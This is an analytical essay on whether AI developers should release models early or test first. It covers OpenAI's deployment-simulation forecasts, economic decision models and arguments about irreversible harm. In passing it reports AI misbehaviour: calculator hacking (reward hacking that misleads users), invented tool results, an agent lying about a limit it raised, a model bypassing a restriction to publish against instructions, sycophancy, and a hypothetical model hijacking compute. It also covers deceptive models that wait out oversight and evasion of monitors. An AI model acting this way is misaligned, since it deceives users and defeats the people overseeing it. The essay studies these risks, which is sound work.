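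A simulation can also have fewer unexpected problems than real use. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant suggested that this is why models suspect a test slightly less often in simulation, since they become suspicious when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly.

### How accurate the forecasts were

A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know which kinds of misbehaviour will become more common. OpenAI's existing tests, called Challenging Prompts, cover only forbidden content. In the 13 forbidden-content cases where the real rate changed by at least 1.5 times, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 (92%), while Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%), which is close to chance. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes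 this large. If smaller changes are also counted, its lead on forbidden content shrinks, with 20 of 27 correct against 16 for Challenging Prompts.

Challenging Prompts are real requests that earlier models answered badly. OpenAI warned in GPT-5.4's system card that it had made these tests difficult on purpose and that their error rates do not represent average use. The error rates therefore predict ordinary behaviour poorly, but they can still show how a model handles hard cases.

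The forecasts of the rates were also fairly good. Across 60 comparisons, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The median error was a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are more than a hundred times as common as others, and forecasts can correlate strongly with real rates just by distinguishing the common kinds from the rare ones.

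It is harder to beat the simple assumption that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than copying the rates from GPT-5.2. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but slightly worse on average by the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. These five examples, in cases per 100,000 replies, include some of its best and worst forecasts:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
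|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating facts it has indicated are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging unhealthy emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results would have given OpenAI a valuable warning, but the one for emotional reliance would have falsely reassured the company. It suggested that the rate would fall slightly, and the rate more than doubled.

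The simulation did best when behaviour changed substantially. It was more accurate than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. This is encouraging because large changes matter most to a developer, but the developer cannot know before release which rates will change substantially, and so cannot tell which forecasts to trust.

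Forecasts made before the release were more accurate on average than estimates based on Challenging Prompts, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.13). The revised forecasts had a clearer advantage, which was still just statistically significant (p = 0.047) after the researchers corrected a mistake that had made Challenging Prompts look worse than they were. They warned against treating the advantage as confirmation because they had already seen the results. They also reported that their main hypothesis, that the forecasts would beat the assumption of no change, was not supported.

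All these figures depend on the grader. If it misses subtle lies before and after release, the forecast will still look accurate. To detect dishonesty, the grader relies partly on reading the model's reasoning, and the researchers acknowledge that future models' reasoning may be harder to read or that the models may learn to hide their intentions.

### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. A user could wrongly think that the model had looked something up. Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted.

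The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. The researchers blame most of this on differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT. They suspect the main problem was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from ChatGPT's. To separate the causes, they also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own release, so that only the environment differed. They estimate that with a perfectly faithful environment, their largest error on any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. They say they have since fixed the software, but another round of forecasts is needed to show how much this helps.

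Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that simulation can find something new. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, and was the only significant new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT during the period. Their automated audit found it when they later simulated that release, but by then they already knew about it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says in one place that the method "was able to surface calculator hacking before release", but the research paper says only that it would have done so. The researchers call the result limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour.

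Even so, this directly challenges the strong form of the argument for iterative deployment. Unexpected failures of this kind are supposed to justify early release, but OpenAI could probably have found this one without releasing the model. Judging by its forecast of the same habit in GPT-5.4, OpenAI would have been less able to predict how common the failure would be.

### Simulating agents

Simulation is harder when a model can act. An agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, and what it does next depends on what those tools return. Testing an unreleased agent without access to live systems is unrealistic, but an agent with access may leak data or break something during the test.

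OpenAI addressed this by having another model imitate the tools. The researchers used about 120,000 records of employees working with the Codex programming agent. They gave the imitating model the original record, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some network services. A judge model then tried to tell the real continuation from the simulated one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the imitating model lacked these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

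This could make limited internal trials safer, such as the one in which OpenAI's long-running model published a result against instructions. But GPT-5.4 was both the imitator and the basis of the judge, so people or other models might notice differences that it missed. The study also gives forecasts for the agent's next model, GPT-5.5, but doesn't compare them with its later behaviour. The original record helps less when the new agent takes a very different path from the old one, so old records would probably have been a poor guide to the long-running model's unusual persistence.

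### Failures too rare to sample

Even a perfect simulation can reveal only the failures that occur in its sample. If each conversation independently has a probability p of containing a failure, the chance that n conversations contain none is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To rule out a failure rate of p or higher with 95% confidence after seeing no failures, researchers need this chance to be 5% or less. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, they need roughly 3/p conversations.

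For a rate of 0.003%, or 3 in 100,000, that means 100,000 conversations without a case. For a rate of one in 100 million, it means 300 million.

This is the minimum, because it assumes the audit never misses a case. OpenAI's researchers assumed only that their audit would notice a new kind of misbehaviour if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. They needed their roughly 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations to rule out rates above about 0.003%. OpenAI says that in its experiments the method could not measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

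A small release can also miss rare failures. If 10,000 people each have ten conversations with a new model, the chance that any of them encounters a one-in-100-million failure is about 0.1%. A full release would probably reveal it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, so even at one conversation each, about five such failures would occur in a week. That may be acceptable if each failure is an offensive reply. But if a single failure could cause a catastrophe, any release large enough to reveal the danger could also cause the catastrophe.

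The calculation also treats conversations as random draws, but people who want to cause harm search for weaknesses and share what they find. An extremely rare failure can become common within days if someone publishes instructions for triggering it. Red teaming is better suited to finding these weaknesses because testers start with the dangerous request.

OpenAI's main study also left out business customers, outside software using its models, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving its models. Someone planning a serious crime could easily fall into one of these groups. The researchers suggest sampling more heavily from risky conversations and correcting for this statistically, but they accept that this would not be enough if a danger came from a new ability that old conversations never used. OpenAI therefore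 describes simulation as an addition to red teaming and other targeted tests, not a replacement for them.

### Learning from the previous release

Defenders of iterative deployment can fairly point out that the method depends on earlier releases. It also worked better with OpenAI's own recent conversations than with WildChat, a public substitute made up of conversations that people had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 1.75 with OpenAI's data and 2.44 with WildChat.

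But the method needs conversations with the *previous* model, and they are just as useful for the next forecast whether or not the company finished testing that model before releasing it. This supports the weak form of the argument but provides little support for the strong form. Even a company with no users of its own could start with WildChat conversations. Forecasts based on them were correct about which of two models would misbehave less about 64% of the time, which is better than chance but not accurate enough to base a launch on.

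The study also gives some support to the premise that lessons carry over from one model to the next. The largest errors came less from using an older model's conversations than from the unrealistic environment. But the GPT-5 models were closely related and released within about seven months. The researchers caution that their results do not show the method would still work after a sudden, large change in what models can do. People might then ask for things that nobody had asked an earlier model to do.

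Early release might not give precise answers either. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during a single release than between one model and the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI kept adjusting ChatGPT's instructions. A few days of real use could therefore also be misleading, and a fair test would compare simulation with a short trial like this.

Releases can also change later models in ways that developers did not plan. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) note that people publish the AI answers they like, and developers then collect these from the web as training data. In their experiment, a program took the place of users and selected a small model's correct solutions to planning puzzles, and the researchers trained the next version on them. After five rounds, the model solved more than twice as many puzzles.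 The researchers show mathematically that this selection acts as a hidden reward, and warn that it could work against safety training. They did not demonstrate such a conflict, but it is a possible risk of repeated release that simulations run on private conversations avoid.

Everyone who wrote the simulation study works for OpenAI, which has an interest in showing both that its releases are informative and that its tests work. Nobody outside the company seems to have replicated the forecasts. The closest independent check is *EvalDetectBench*, which tested whether rewriting the end of a conversation hides its origin, not whether the forecasts come true. Outsiders could use WildChat to make their own forecasts, though they would usually have to grade replies without seeing the model's reasoning. In OpenAI's trial, the average error for dishonesty and similar faults was a factor of 3.1 without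 the reasoning and 2.5 with it, a difference that may be due to chance. Outsiders would still need the developer's private data to check their forecasts against a representative sample of real use.

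## Decision models: when releasing early is better than waiting

Tests and simulations do not predict a model's behaviour perfectly, so developers always decide on a release with some uncertainty. A developer can release the model now and learn from its use, or wait to learn more first and give up some benefits. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, originally to help governments decide whether to build on wild land. Their decision models cannot measure how dangerous an AI system is, but they show which facts the decision depends on.

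### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied development that nobody can undo. Suppose that building on a piece of land is equally likely to bring a gain of 10 or a loss of 6, and that a planner can learn which by waiting. The average is a gain of 2, so a planner who considers only the average will build. A planner who waits will build only in the good case, which is worth 5 on average, so being able to wait is worth 3.

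Economists call this difference option value, or quasi-option value. If B is the uncertain later benefit of building, and leaving the land alone is worth 0, the option value is E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0), where E is the average over possible outcomes. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that option value is never negative, even for a planner who doesn't mind taking risks. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) applies similar reasoning to a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who replace an uncertain outcome with its average will make irreversible decisions too often.

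Waiting also gives up whatever building would earn in the meantime. If building at once would earn more than 3 before the outcome became known, the planner should build. Arrow and Fisher accepted this, and treated irreversibility as lowering the benefits of an action rather than as a reason never to take it.

According to the OECD, waiting has this value only when a decision combines uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. Releasing open weights is irreversible, and a hosted model can also do lasting harm before the developer withdraws it. But a developer gains nothing by waiting for the remaining tests if it would release the model whatever they showed.

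### Facts that people learn only from use

In Arrow and Fisher's model, the planner learns the outcome by waiting, whether or not anyone builds. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this independent learning. They contrast it with dependent learning, where the development itself produces the information. An oil company, for example, may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California. Fisher and Hanemann agree with their critics that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development.

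But they thought independent learning was often more relevant when the uncertainty was about environmental damage. For example, biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down.

OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment treats AI more like the oil. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes a 2025 interview in which Altman said of AI's risks that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". "Only" is too strong, since outside testers caught o3 cheating before its release. But some facts, such as how common a kind of misuse will be, can be learned only from use.

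Fisher and Hanemann point out that even when people can learn only from use, the right policy depends on how much use they need. An oil company can find out whether a field contains oil without drilling all of it. If a small trial would reveal most of what a full release would, the need to learn from use is an argument for the trial rather than a full release.

### Gans's case for faster adoption

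*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models dependent learning. A planner chooses how widely society adopts AI in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b per period. With probability μ, AI is harmful and also does damage d per period, where d is larger than b. Partial adoption brings the same fraction of both. If AI is harmful, the chance that the planner finds out after the first period equals the level of adoption in that period, so the planner can't discover the harm without some adoption.

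If the planner can reverse the decision, full adoption in the first period is worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b,

where δ is the weight the planner gives to the second period. The first two terms are the benefit and expected damage in the first period. The last is the benefit in the second, when the planner continues only if AI has proved harmless. The total is positive when μ is below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb). (Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which does not follow from this payoff.)

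Suppose b is 1, d is 5 and δ is 0.9. A planner who could learn nothing from use would adopt AI only if the chance of harm were below 20%, but one who learns should accept up to 32%. At 30%, the planner who learns expects to lose 0.5 in the first period and gain 0.63 in the second.

If the planner cannot reduce adoption later, the best policy changes, even with the same numbers. At a 30% chance of harm, the planner should not adopt AI at all. At 15%, the planner should start with about 73% adoption instead of 100%, so that part of society avoids the harm if it appears.

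Gans compares this with what he calls lab learning, in which researchers can discover the harm without anyone adopting AI. The table shows how each kind of learning changes adoption in the first period, compared with adoption under a planner who cannot learn. An optimist here is someone who expects the benefits to exceed the damage.

| Source of learning | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
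|---|---|---|
| Use | Faster | Slower for an optimist; can be faster for a pessimist |
| Laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist; no change for a pessimist |

Learning from use therefore favours faster adoption most clearly when adoption is reversible. Gans also finds that reducing the damage AI can do in this case makes learning from use less valuable, because there is less harm to discover and avoid.

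### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) reach a more cautious conclusion in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but might cause a disaster. If it does, some sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes society a little more confident that it will never come, however many sectors have switched. Sectors should therefore switch gradually, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage.

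In their numerical example, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and the damage would be one to five times what they produced with it. By the model's formula, the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. Under the best policy, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth slows adoption because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, while a short delay gives up little of its long-run benefits. If the damage is small compared with the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

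Acemoglu and Lensman disagree with Gans mainly about how people learn. They assume that learning does not depend on adoption, partly for simplicity and partly because people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread use. They acknowledge that society might learn something from early adoption, and they leave experiments in a few sectors to future research. Gans doubts that people can learn in a laboratory how AI will affect schools or social media, where people change their behaviour in response to it.

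Both sides use schools as an example. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that it may be impossible to remove ChatGPT from secondary schools even if it proves to harm learning. If both sides are right, people could discover the harm only by using AI, and by then it might be too late to reverse its adoption. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans advised running small experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, and making adoption easier to reverse.

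Neither model settles whether a company should release a particular system with a month of testing left. Both describe adoption by a whole society, and each version assumes that people learn either from use or without it, whereas a developer can learn both ways.

### An illustration with tests and use

The two can be compared with an invented example. A developer has a model that could be used for two periods and has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Using the model is worth 10 per period. A dangerous model causes harm H once, in its first period of full release, and the developer then withdraws it. Testing takes one period, catches 80% of dangerous models and never flags a safe model as dangerous.

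| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 − 0.1H | 9 | 19 − 0.1H |
| Test first | 0 | 9.2 − 0.02H | 9.2 − 0.02H |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the developer releases now, it gets the full benefit in the first period, with a 10% chance of the harm and a 90% chance that the model is still in use in the second period. If the developer tests first, it loses a period of use. The model then has a 92% chance of passing, which is the 90% chance that it is safe plus a 2% chance that it is dangerous but the tests miss it.

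Early release is better than testing first when 19 − 0.1H is greater than 9.2 − 0.02H, or when H is below 122.5. This limit is slightly more than the value of 12 periods of use. If a period is a month, the developer should wait for the tests whenever the possible harm is greater than the value of about a year's use. If the tests took only a week and were just as good, the limit would be about 12 weeks' use. The limit stays the same if the model is used for more than two periods, because testing still delays release by only one period.

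Testing first is not always the alternative, however. Once H exceeds 460, even a model that has passed its tests is too dangerous to release, and the best choice is never to release it. The quality of the tests determines how wide the range between these limits is:

| Dangerous models caught | Release now is best | Test first is best | Never releasing is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | H below 105 | 105 to 1,810 | Above 1,810 |
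| 80% | H below 122.5 | 122.5 to 460 | Above 460 |
| 60% | H below 160 | 160 to 235 | Above 235 |
| 50% or less | H below 190 | Not for any H | Above 190 |

Weaker tests strengthen the case for early release, as its defenders claim, but only up to a harm of 190. Beyond that, releasing the model untested is worse than not releasing it. People who argue that developers should learn from use because tests are unreliable leave out this third option of not releasing the model.

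False alarms would also make testing less attractive, but they matter less than missed dangerous models. If the tests wrongly rejected 10% of safe models, the limit for early release would rise only from 122.5 to about 134.

### When a small release is better than testing

The developer could instead release the model to 5% of its users in the first period. Suppose this always reveals whether the model is dangerous, and that harm is proportional to the number of users. The small release then brings a benefit of 0.5 and an expected harm of 0.005H in the first period, followed by a benefit of 9 in the second. Its total value is 9.5 − 0.005H, which is higher than the value of testing first, whatever H is. The small release is also better than a full release if H is above 100, and better than never releasing the model if H is below 1,900.

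This result, the best for iterative deployment in the example, assumes that harm scales with exposure. That is reasonable for a chatbot that flatters its users, since each conversation mainly affects the person having it. But a single use might do all the harm, for example if the model helps someone release a dangerous pathogen. The small release is then worth 9.5 − 0.1H. It is worth less than testing first once H exceeds 3.75, and it is always worse than a full release, because it carries the same risk for less benefit.

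Many dangers fall between these extremes. Suppose ten people in the user population would misuse the model, and any one of them could do the full harm. A random 5% of users would include at least one of them about 40% of the time. Testing first would then be better than the small release once H exceeded about 15. A developer can lower that risk by choosing trusted users instead of random ones, but it may then learn less about misuse.

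The small release also has to reveal the danger. If it revealed only half of dangerous models and the developer then released the rest to everyone, testing first would be better once H exceeded about 23. The small release would have to reveal at least 85% of dangerous models to be better at every level of harm. A small release can miss a danger, as OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update did.

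In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a developer can beta test an AI system on a limited number of users. Each additional user adds less information than the last, so when the risk is too high for a full release, it is still worth trying the system on some people. In Gans's reversible model, information grows in proportion to use, so the best choice is always full adoption or none. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about how much use people need in order to learn, which is Fisher and Hanemann's question.

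However, Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that harm to other people is proportional to the number of users. If nobody can reverse a release, beta testing has no value in their model, and a regulator should either allow the system or forbid it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, repeats a similar warning from earlier work, that spending a little to keep a choice open makes sense only if the possible loss has a limit and there is a real decision left to make afterwards.

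### Harm to others, rivals and unknown probabilities

The example counts all benefits and harms together, as Gans's single planner does, but a company may receive most of the benefits and bear little of the harm. Suppose it receives all the benefits and bears a tenth of the harm. It will then prefer early release to testing first whenever H is below 1,225, rather than 122.5. At an H of 1,000, early release is worth 9 to the company and testing first is worth 7.2, but early release is a net loss of 81 for society.

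Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms adopt new technology too quickly for this reason. Guerreiro and colleagues add that developers may sincerely believe their systems are safer than other people think. Making developers pay for any damage would not fully correct this, because an optimistic developer does not expect to pay. Guerreiro and colleagues propose that a regulator require a limited trial when the risk is high and use the results to decide whether to permit a wider release.

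Rivals can change the result in either direction. If a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model, one company's delay prevents less harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a model of open-weight releases, therefore includes substitutes that both attackers and defenders can obtain while a developer waits. But a release can also help attackers directly. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a public release gives attackers and defenders a new model at the same time, whereas an early release to defenders alone leaves attackers one generation behind. With the settings chosen for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the limited release was better because it gave defenders time to prepare. This result depends on the developer knowing whom to trust and keeping the model from attackers.

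The example also leaves out anything the developer learns that would make its next model safer. Such lessons favour early release if they come in time to help and still apply. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models when developers should pause for safety research. In its model, knowledge can lose value as AI becomes more capable, and people face danger while researchers are learning. A developer that counts future lessons as a benefit of early release should subtract both the lost value and the danger.

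The probability that the AI model is dangerous is the hardest number to estimate. At 10%, early release is better than testing for any H below 122.5. At 1% the limit is about 1,250, and at 30% it is 39. Two people who agree about everything else can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they estimate this probability differently. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% by taking the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts, about 10%, and doubling it to allow for lesser disasters. That figure is adequate for showing how a decision model works, but too arbitrary to justify a launch.

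The size of the harm is uncertain too. Acemoglu and Lensman note that if adoption may be irreversible, any chance of large damage makes a longer delay worthwhile, even when the expected damage is small. The philosophical case against trial and error starts from harms so large that nobody could learn from them.

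## The objection from irreversible and catastrophic harm

Trial and error works only if people notice a failure, survive it and can still correct its cause. Most software failures meet these conditions. The objection to iterative deployment is that failures of advanced AI may not, and that a company used to fixing its products after release may discover this too late.

People who make the objection rely on three claims. The harm may be too large for anyone to recover from, the fault may stay hidden until it causes damage, or the lessons from weaker systems may not apply to stronger ones. A good reply to one claim may not answer the others.

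### Harm too large to learn from

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is a personal and endurable loss, while a genocide is terminal for the group targeted. He called a risk existential if it would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He wrote that such risks leave "no opportunity to learn from errors". Waiting to see what happens and then limiting the damage is therefore unworkable, so people have to foresee the danger and accept the sacrifices needed to prevent it.

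One of Bostrom's examples is the first atomic bomb. Before the test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Scientists now know that this was physically impossible, but setting off a bomb would have been a reckless way to find out. Similar worries about particle accelerators have a more reassuring answer. Bostrom points out that cosmic rays naturally collide at far higher energy densities than accelerators then reached, though he allows that other factors might matter. People can therefore sometimes find evidence about a dangerous experiment without performing it, which Fisher and Hanemann called independent learning.

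Bostrom's list of existential risks includes a badly programmed superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than people. His argument applies only to releases that could cause such a disaster, so it was no reason to withhold ChatGPT in 2022. A defender of iterative deployment can accept the argument and reply that people will be able to learn from the survivable mistakes of weak systems before strong systems make fatal ones. That reply works only if people can see the early mistakes and the lessons still apply later.

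### Harm that stays hidden

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, describes iterative design as a loop in which engineers try something, see what goes wrong and change it until it works. He thinks humanity will probably survive if this loop works for advanced AI, so he wants safety researchers to focus on the cases where it fails. His example is a fusion generator that nobody thinks to check for use as a bomb.

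In another, a software executive worried about errors pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. They can do this by fixing faults or by stopping the program from reporting them. Wentworth thinks that training a model on human ratings has the same weakness. The model can get a good rating by behaving well or by making its faults harder to notice, so each round of training may remove some problems and conceal the rest. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o partly supports him, since users' ratings helped to make the model sycophantic and the sycophantic version then looked like a success in OpenAI's A/B test. But users noticed the most exaggerated flattery within days.

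Some faults are hard to see even when nobody has a reason to hide them. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and its harm to people became clear only after decades of widespread use. Wentworth also imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder, which looks no more dangerous to him than any other strange ritual. An AI adviser could warn him, but he doesn't know enough to tell a true warning from a false one. He could test the warning only by following instructions he doesn't understand from an adviser he has no reason to trust.

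These examples show the limits of testing as well as of learning from use. A short laboratory test would have missed the harm from leaded petrol, and pressure to produce good results can hide faults from testers as well as from customers. Wentworth argues against relying on trial and error at all, even before release.

Critics replied that Wentworth treats the loop as either working or failing, when it may work to some degree. They argued that training on ratings might fix enough problems to matter, and that an early failure might lead researchers to a better method. Wentworth answered that such middle cases are rare, because companies already have commercial reasons to fix whatever people can easily notice. He is nearly certain that relying on the loop will fail for artificial general intelligence. His examples make hidden failure plausible, but they are analogies and don't justify near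 certainty.

### Lessons that do not transfer

Before Altman published "Planning for AGI and beyond" in 2023, he showed a draft to Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Soares commented that continually deploying weak systems would not help with the one-shot problems he expected, and he doubted that it would smooth out the sharp changes he foresaw. The approach also struck him as a rationalisation for continuing the enjoyable work of making AI more capable. Soares later judged that Altman's revisions allowed for other views but did not engage much with the disagreement.

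Soares mostly stated his disagreement rather than arguing for it. One argument that would support him is that a deceptive model might behave well while people can correct it, then stop once it has enough power to resist. People could not learn what such a model would do with that power by observing earlier models that never had it.

People can then learn very little from a good record. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. If a safe model and a deceptive one waiting for an opportunity to cause harm are equally likely to behave well for a year, a year of good behaviour doesn't change the odds between them. Years without a disaster are reassuring in Acemoglu and Lensman's decision model because a disaster, if one is coming, is assumed to be as likely to strike in one year as in the next. That assumption doesn't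 hold for an AI model that waits for its opportunity.

The argument is weaker if models deceive people clumsily before they can do it well, because developers can learn from the clumsy attempts. For example, Apollo caught an agent running on one of OpenAI's models lying about a limit it had raised. Soares also mentioned learning from existing models by studying how they work internally. He thought researchers would have many years of such work to do if AI stopped becoming more capable. A company can do that research on a model it has not released, so delaying release would not prevent it.

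### Smaller steps

OpenAI replies that frequent releases, each slightly more capable than the last, keep every surprise small. The first model to deceive people would do it badly, and the first to help an attacker would help only a little.

However, steady improvement in a model's skills can abruptly change what it can accomplish. Suppose a cyberattack takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in about 0.5% of its attempts (0.9^50). At 95% it succeeds in about 8%, and at 99% in about 61%.

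Frequent releases do help in this example, because a company that releases the 95% model gets a warning it would miss if it went straight from 90% to 99%. But the warning is useful only if somebody notices the successful attacks and the damage is survivable. Testers could also get the warning without a release, by measuring how often the model completes each step.

This reply works only if progress is continuous and the company releases its models as it develops them. If the company keeps much stronger models for its own use, the public sees only small improvements even when the company has made large ones. Even continuous progress may not leave enough time. Engineers may eventually solve a problem by trial and error, but competitors may build the dangerous version first, and the problem may change with each new model.

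A defender who wants small steps has no particular reason to skip tests, since skipping the last month of testing does not make a model less capable.

### Resilience instead of anticipation

Another reply is that attempts to foresee dangers also fail. In the 1980s, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that a society that forbids any trial until someone proves it safe loses knowledge and wealth that would help it cope with surprises. He generally favored resilience, the ability to recover from harm, over trying to prevent every harm in advance.

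Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a similar case in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that treats AI as a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet. They think risk analysis and precaution suit AI poorly because its risks are hard to establish before deployment. They would put more effort into early-warning systems, reports of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. They also want stronger defences where attacks occur. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email filter can check the incoming message for signs of fraud.

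Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, and better AI can help detect deception as well as commit it. They also expect organisations to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tries to steal them, its owner will shut it down long before it controls a factory.

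That last point addresses the fear of a crude, over-literal machine better than the fear of a deceptive one, because a deceptive machine would do well on the minor tasks. It also depends on people being patient, and Altman was not patient with Codex.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of learning from use is a cautious one. Developers of self-driving cars collected data on real roads and used it to improve the cars, but safety limited how far they could expand each trial, so the process took more than two decades. Waymo deployed conservatively and had the best safety results of the four companies Narayanan and Kapoor compare, and they think safety helped it succeed commercially. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence. The example supports the weak form of iterative deployment.

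Resilience does not depend on continuous progress in the way that releasing AI in small steps does. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods may improve suddenly. They rely instead on AI spreading slowly through the economy, because people and organisations take decades to change how they work. This is a reasonable expectation for hospitals or factories, but it is less reassuring about a model that could cause great damage over the internet without anyone adopting it first. They also set aside military AI altogether.

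They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intentions, a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They also consider estimates of its probability too poorly founded to guide policy. If they are right, the thresholds in decision models lack a crucial input. But they concede that some measures they favour, such as publishing models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control. That is a serious drawback if people cannot tell which kind of future they are in. And a society can build most of the defences they recommend before a model is released, so the need for resilience is not in itself a reason to release the model sooner.

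### Rollback and incident response

O'Brien and colleagues give a more practical answer. They assume some dangerous models will pass the tests, and describe how developers can prepare to contain them. A company should decide in advance what will trigger action and who may take it, then monitor the model and restrict it or shut it down when something goes wrong. Afterwards, it should work out why the tests missed the fault.

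In one of their invented examples, a model working on an antiviral drug secretly hijacks other customers' requests to gain computing power. Between one and two in the morning, about 15% of its answers have nothing to do with the questions, well above the preset limit of 3%, so access shuts off automatically for all but essential customers. By five o'clock the night team concludes there has been a hack. The team shuts the model down without waking the chief executive because the risk is high and the cause is still unknown. After tracing the hack to the model, the company refuses to bring back any earlier model until it has checked for the same fault. OpenAI did not take that precaution when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

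Iterative deployment works if a team can notice a problem and respond to it before the harm becomes irreversible. The night team has an easy case, because irrelevant answers are obvious and customers complain about them. OpenAI's long-running model took only about an hour to get around a restriction and publish a result that the company could not make secret again.

O'Brien and colleagues warn that skilled attackers, or models themselves, may evade monitoring, and that automated systems can fail quickly. Staff may also have too much data to examine, or start ignoring alarms after too many false ones. If someone uses a model to design a pathogen and circulates the design, the company can close the account and try to stop the next person, but it cannot contain the design. The tools are also of little use for models with open weights.

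A company may hesitate to shut down a model even when it could do so in time, because a shutdown costs money, damages its reputation and may lose customers to a less careful rival. O'Brien and colleagues suggest settling refunds and service guarantees in advance, so that the company is not under contractual pressure to restore a dangerous model.

A company can roll back a release by withdrawing the model, even after a sudden jump in capability, provided that it still has control and the model cannot resist. But rollback does little about hidden faults, and it prevents a very large harm only if the company acts before the harm occurs. O'Brien and colleagues offer it as an addition to testing, because good safety engineering means trying to remove hazards before having to respond to accidents.

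### The deaths behind the ChatGPT lawsuits

In Bostrom's scheme, a single death is a personal risk, but it is terminal in the same sense as extinction because the person cannot recover. A company whose model causes a death can withdraw the model, pay damages and improve the next one, so the failure is reversible only for the company.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later discussed suicidal thoughts with it. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, about two weeks before the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in August. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports their claim that the chatbot encouraged him and gave him detailed instructions. They accuse the company of putting profits before children's safety and failing to warn parents about known dangers.

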